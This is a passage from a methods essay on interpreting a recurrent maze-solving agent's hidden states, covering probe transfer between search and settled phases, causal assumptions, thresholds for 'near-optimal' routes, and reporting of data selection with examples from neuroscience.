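| New side chosen after random edit, either phase | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across mazes, the 95% margin of error for an average over 500 mazes would be about 1.3 points. For an edit that works 55% of the time, tried once per maze, the margin would be about 4.4 points. The large differences in the table would be much larger than these margins.

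Finding a shared code would support the claim and mean that settled laps are an adequate sample for studying this variable, but it would not show that the agent has a map of the whole maze.

If the codes are separate, the goal's side is readable in both phases, but a finding from settled laps doesn't apply to the search. Before concluding that they are separate, the analyst should keep each probe's weights and refit only its offset on training mazes from the other phase. If the accuracy recovers, the phases share a direction and only the average hidden state has shifted between them. If it doesn't, the analyst should repeat the edits during the search with the exploratory probe, because the settled probe's failure during the search is little evidence about whether the agent uses the exploratory code.

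In the last outcome, the settled probe passes, but editing along its direction has no more effect than a random edit. The probe may have picked up a trace of the last several moves, since an agent that has been heading right on a direct route usually still has the goal on its right. Adding those moves to the floor would test this. The claim has failed, but the agent may still store the goal's location in a form that a linear probe can't read.

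Even a successful edit supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026; not the maze researchers Li and Liu) propose that interpretability researchers state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one core assumption, and explain what changes if key assumptions fail. Here the analyst assumes that the edit changes nothing relevant except the goal's side, and that the network handles the edited state normally. The first assumption would be in doubt if the edit also made the agent bump into walls more often, and the second if the edited states lay unusually far from every recorded state.

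Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers, and seven had neither a test of an assumption nor a sensitivity analysis. They also report no such section in 30 other papers, but their coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those, so they were unlikely to notice one in the main text.

All of these results would concern one trained network. To make a claim about the training method, the analyst would have to repeat the study on several networks trained from different random starting weights.

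### Choosing a threshold for "near-optimal"

Li and Liu describe the paths and strategies they sampled as near-optimal but give no numerical cut-off. In a simulated maze, an analyst can calculate the shortest route exactly and divide its length by the length of the agent's route. A ratio of 1 means the agent took a shortest route.

The number of extra moves is easier to interpret than the ratio, because the same ratio means different things in different mazes. On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of moves, not counting collisions with walls. If the shortest route has 18 moves, the next possible lengths are 20 and 22, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.82. If it has 6 moves, the next possible length is 8, with a ratio of 0.75. A cut-off of 0.85 therefore allows two extra moves in the first maze and none in the second.

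The limit on how many moves a route may take beyond the shortest one should depend on the claim. A claim about how the network finds shortest routes allows no extra moves, but a claim about the strategy the agent settles on should have no limit, because a habitual detour is part of that strategy. "Settled" and "near-optimal" therefore need separate labels. If the claim requires some tolerance, the analyst can set it from route lengths in separate pilot mazes, without looking at any hidden states.

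An average does not show how the routes are distributed. If Li and Liu's path optimality of 0.92 is an average of such ratios, it could come from 20% perfect routes and 80% with a ratio of 0.90, or from 84% perfect routes and 16% with a ratio of 0.50. A cut-off of 0.95 would keep 20% of the routes in the first case and 84% in the second.

To show that a conclusion doesn't depend on the cut-off, the analyst repeats the whole analysis, including the fitting of the probes, over a range of values. The test mazes should stay the same, and the report should give the number of routes that remain at each value. But every looser selection contains the stricter ones, so the results can look stable even when the added routes behave differently. These invented figures show the problem:

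| Extra moves | Mazes | Probe accuracy in this group | Accuracy for all routes up to this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 94% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 150 | 90% | 93.4% |
| 4 or more | 50 | 60% | 91.7% |

The last column changes by only 2.3 points, but accuracy is 34 points lower in the worst group than in the best. The analyst should report results for each group as well as the cumulative results.

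A threshold can affect some of a study's conclusions and not others. Among the 153 automata that Allchin tested, the networks recovered the hidden state in 47. Of these, 15 counted as poorly controlled with a reward threshold of 0.80, 21 with 0.85 and 31 with 0.90. Most of the 47 therefore counted as well controlled at the first two thresholds, but not at the third. The threshold had no effect on the 106 failures to encode the state, because those were judged without using reward.

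### Reporting how the sample was chosen

Neuroscientists have gone further than interpretability researchers in standardising how they select recordings. In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025) compared recordings from the same brain location made in ten laboratories. They used twelve exclusion criteria and published ten of them as general guidelines, called RIGOR. They kept the other two separate because these applied only to their study. One required a mouse to complete at least 400 trials, and the other required at least three sessions from each laboratory for comparisons between laboratories.

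A maze study can make the same distinction. Checks that each hidden state belongs to the right move, or that every activation lies between −1 and 1, apply to any analysis of this GRU, while rules for "settled" and "near-optimal" depend on the question. But quality checks alone don't guarantee that a result will replicate. After Banga and colleagues applied theirs, firing rates were reproducible across laboratories, but the proportion of neurons that responded to a particular task variable sometimes was not.

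Reports should also state how many samples there were before and after each filter, so that readers can judge how selective the final sample is. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports 621,733 recorded units, of which 75,708, or 12%, passed as well-isolated single neurons. It analysed only trials in which the mouse first moved the wheel between 0.08 and 2 seconds after the stimulus, and states that 22.8% of first movements came before this window.

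Labelling doubtful data is better than deleting them. *Multimodal single-cell dataset of juvenile rat neocortical interneurons* includes the result of every quality check, so users can apply stricter limits. Only 176 of its 364 electrical recordings passed all four checks, and baseline noise caused most of the failures. A maze dataset could likewise include a phase label, the number of extra moves and the closure error for every attempt. Another researcher could then change the definition of "settled" without running the agent again.

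For interpretability, Lan and colleagues recommend reporting the datasets, thresholds, interventions and code, testing on random or complete portions of the data, and including negative cases. They want such guidelines to set minimum requirements and warn against treating them as proof that a study is correct. For a study of a recurrent agent's hidden states, readers need at least the following:

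- Policy and action rule: which trained network the analyst recorded, whether its actions were greedy, sampled or random, and which resets cleared the hidden state.
- Phases: how the analyst defined them, and how many mazes and states came from each.
- Discarded data: the share of runs and states lost at each stage, including mazes the agent never solved.
- Filters: every threshold and tolerance, when the analyst chose it, and the results for other values.
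- Controls: the scores of simple inputs, untrained networks and edits of equal size.
- Held-out unit: whether the test data came from new steps, attempts, mazes or trained networks.
- Closed-loop tests: what the analyst changed in the running agent, when and by how much, and what happened in every run, including those in which the agent never settled.
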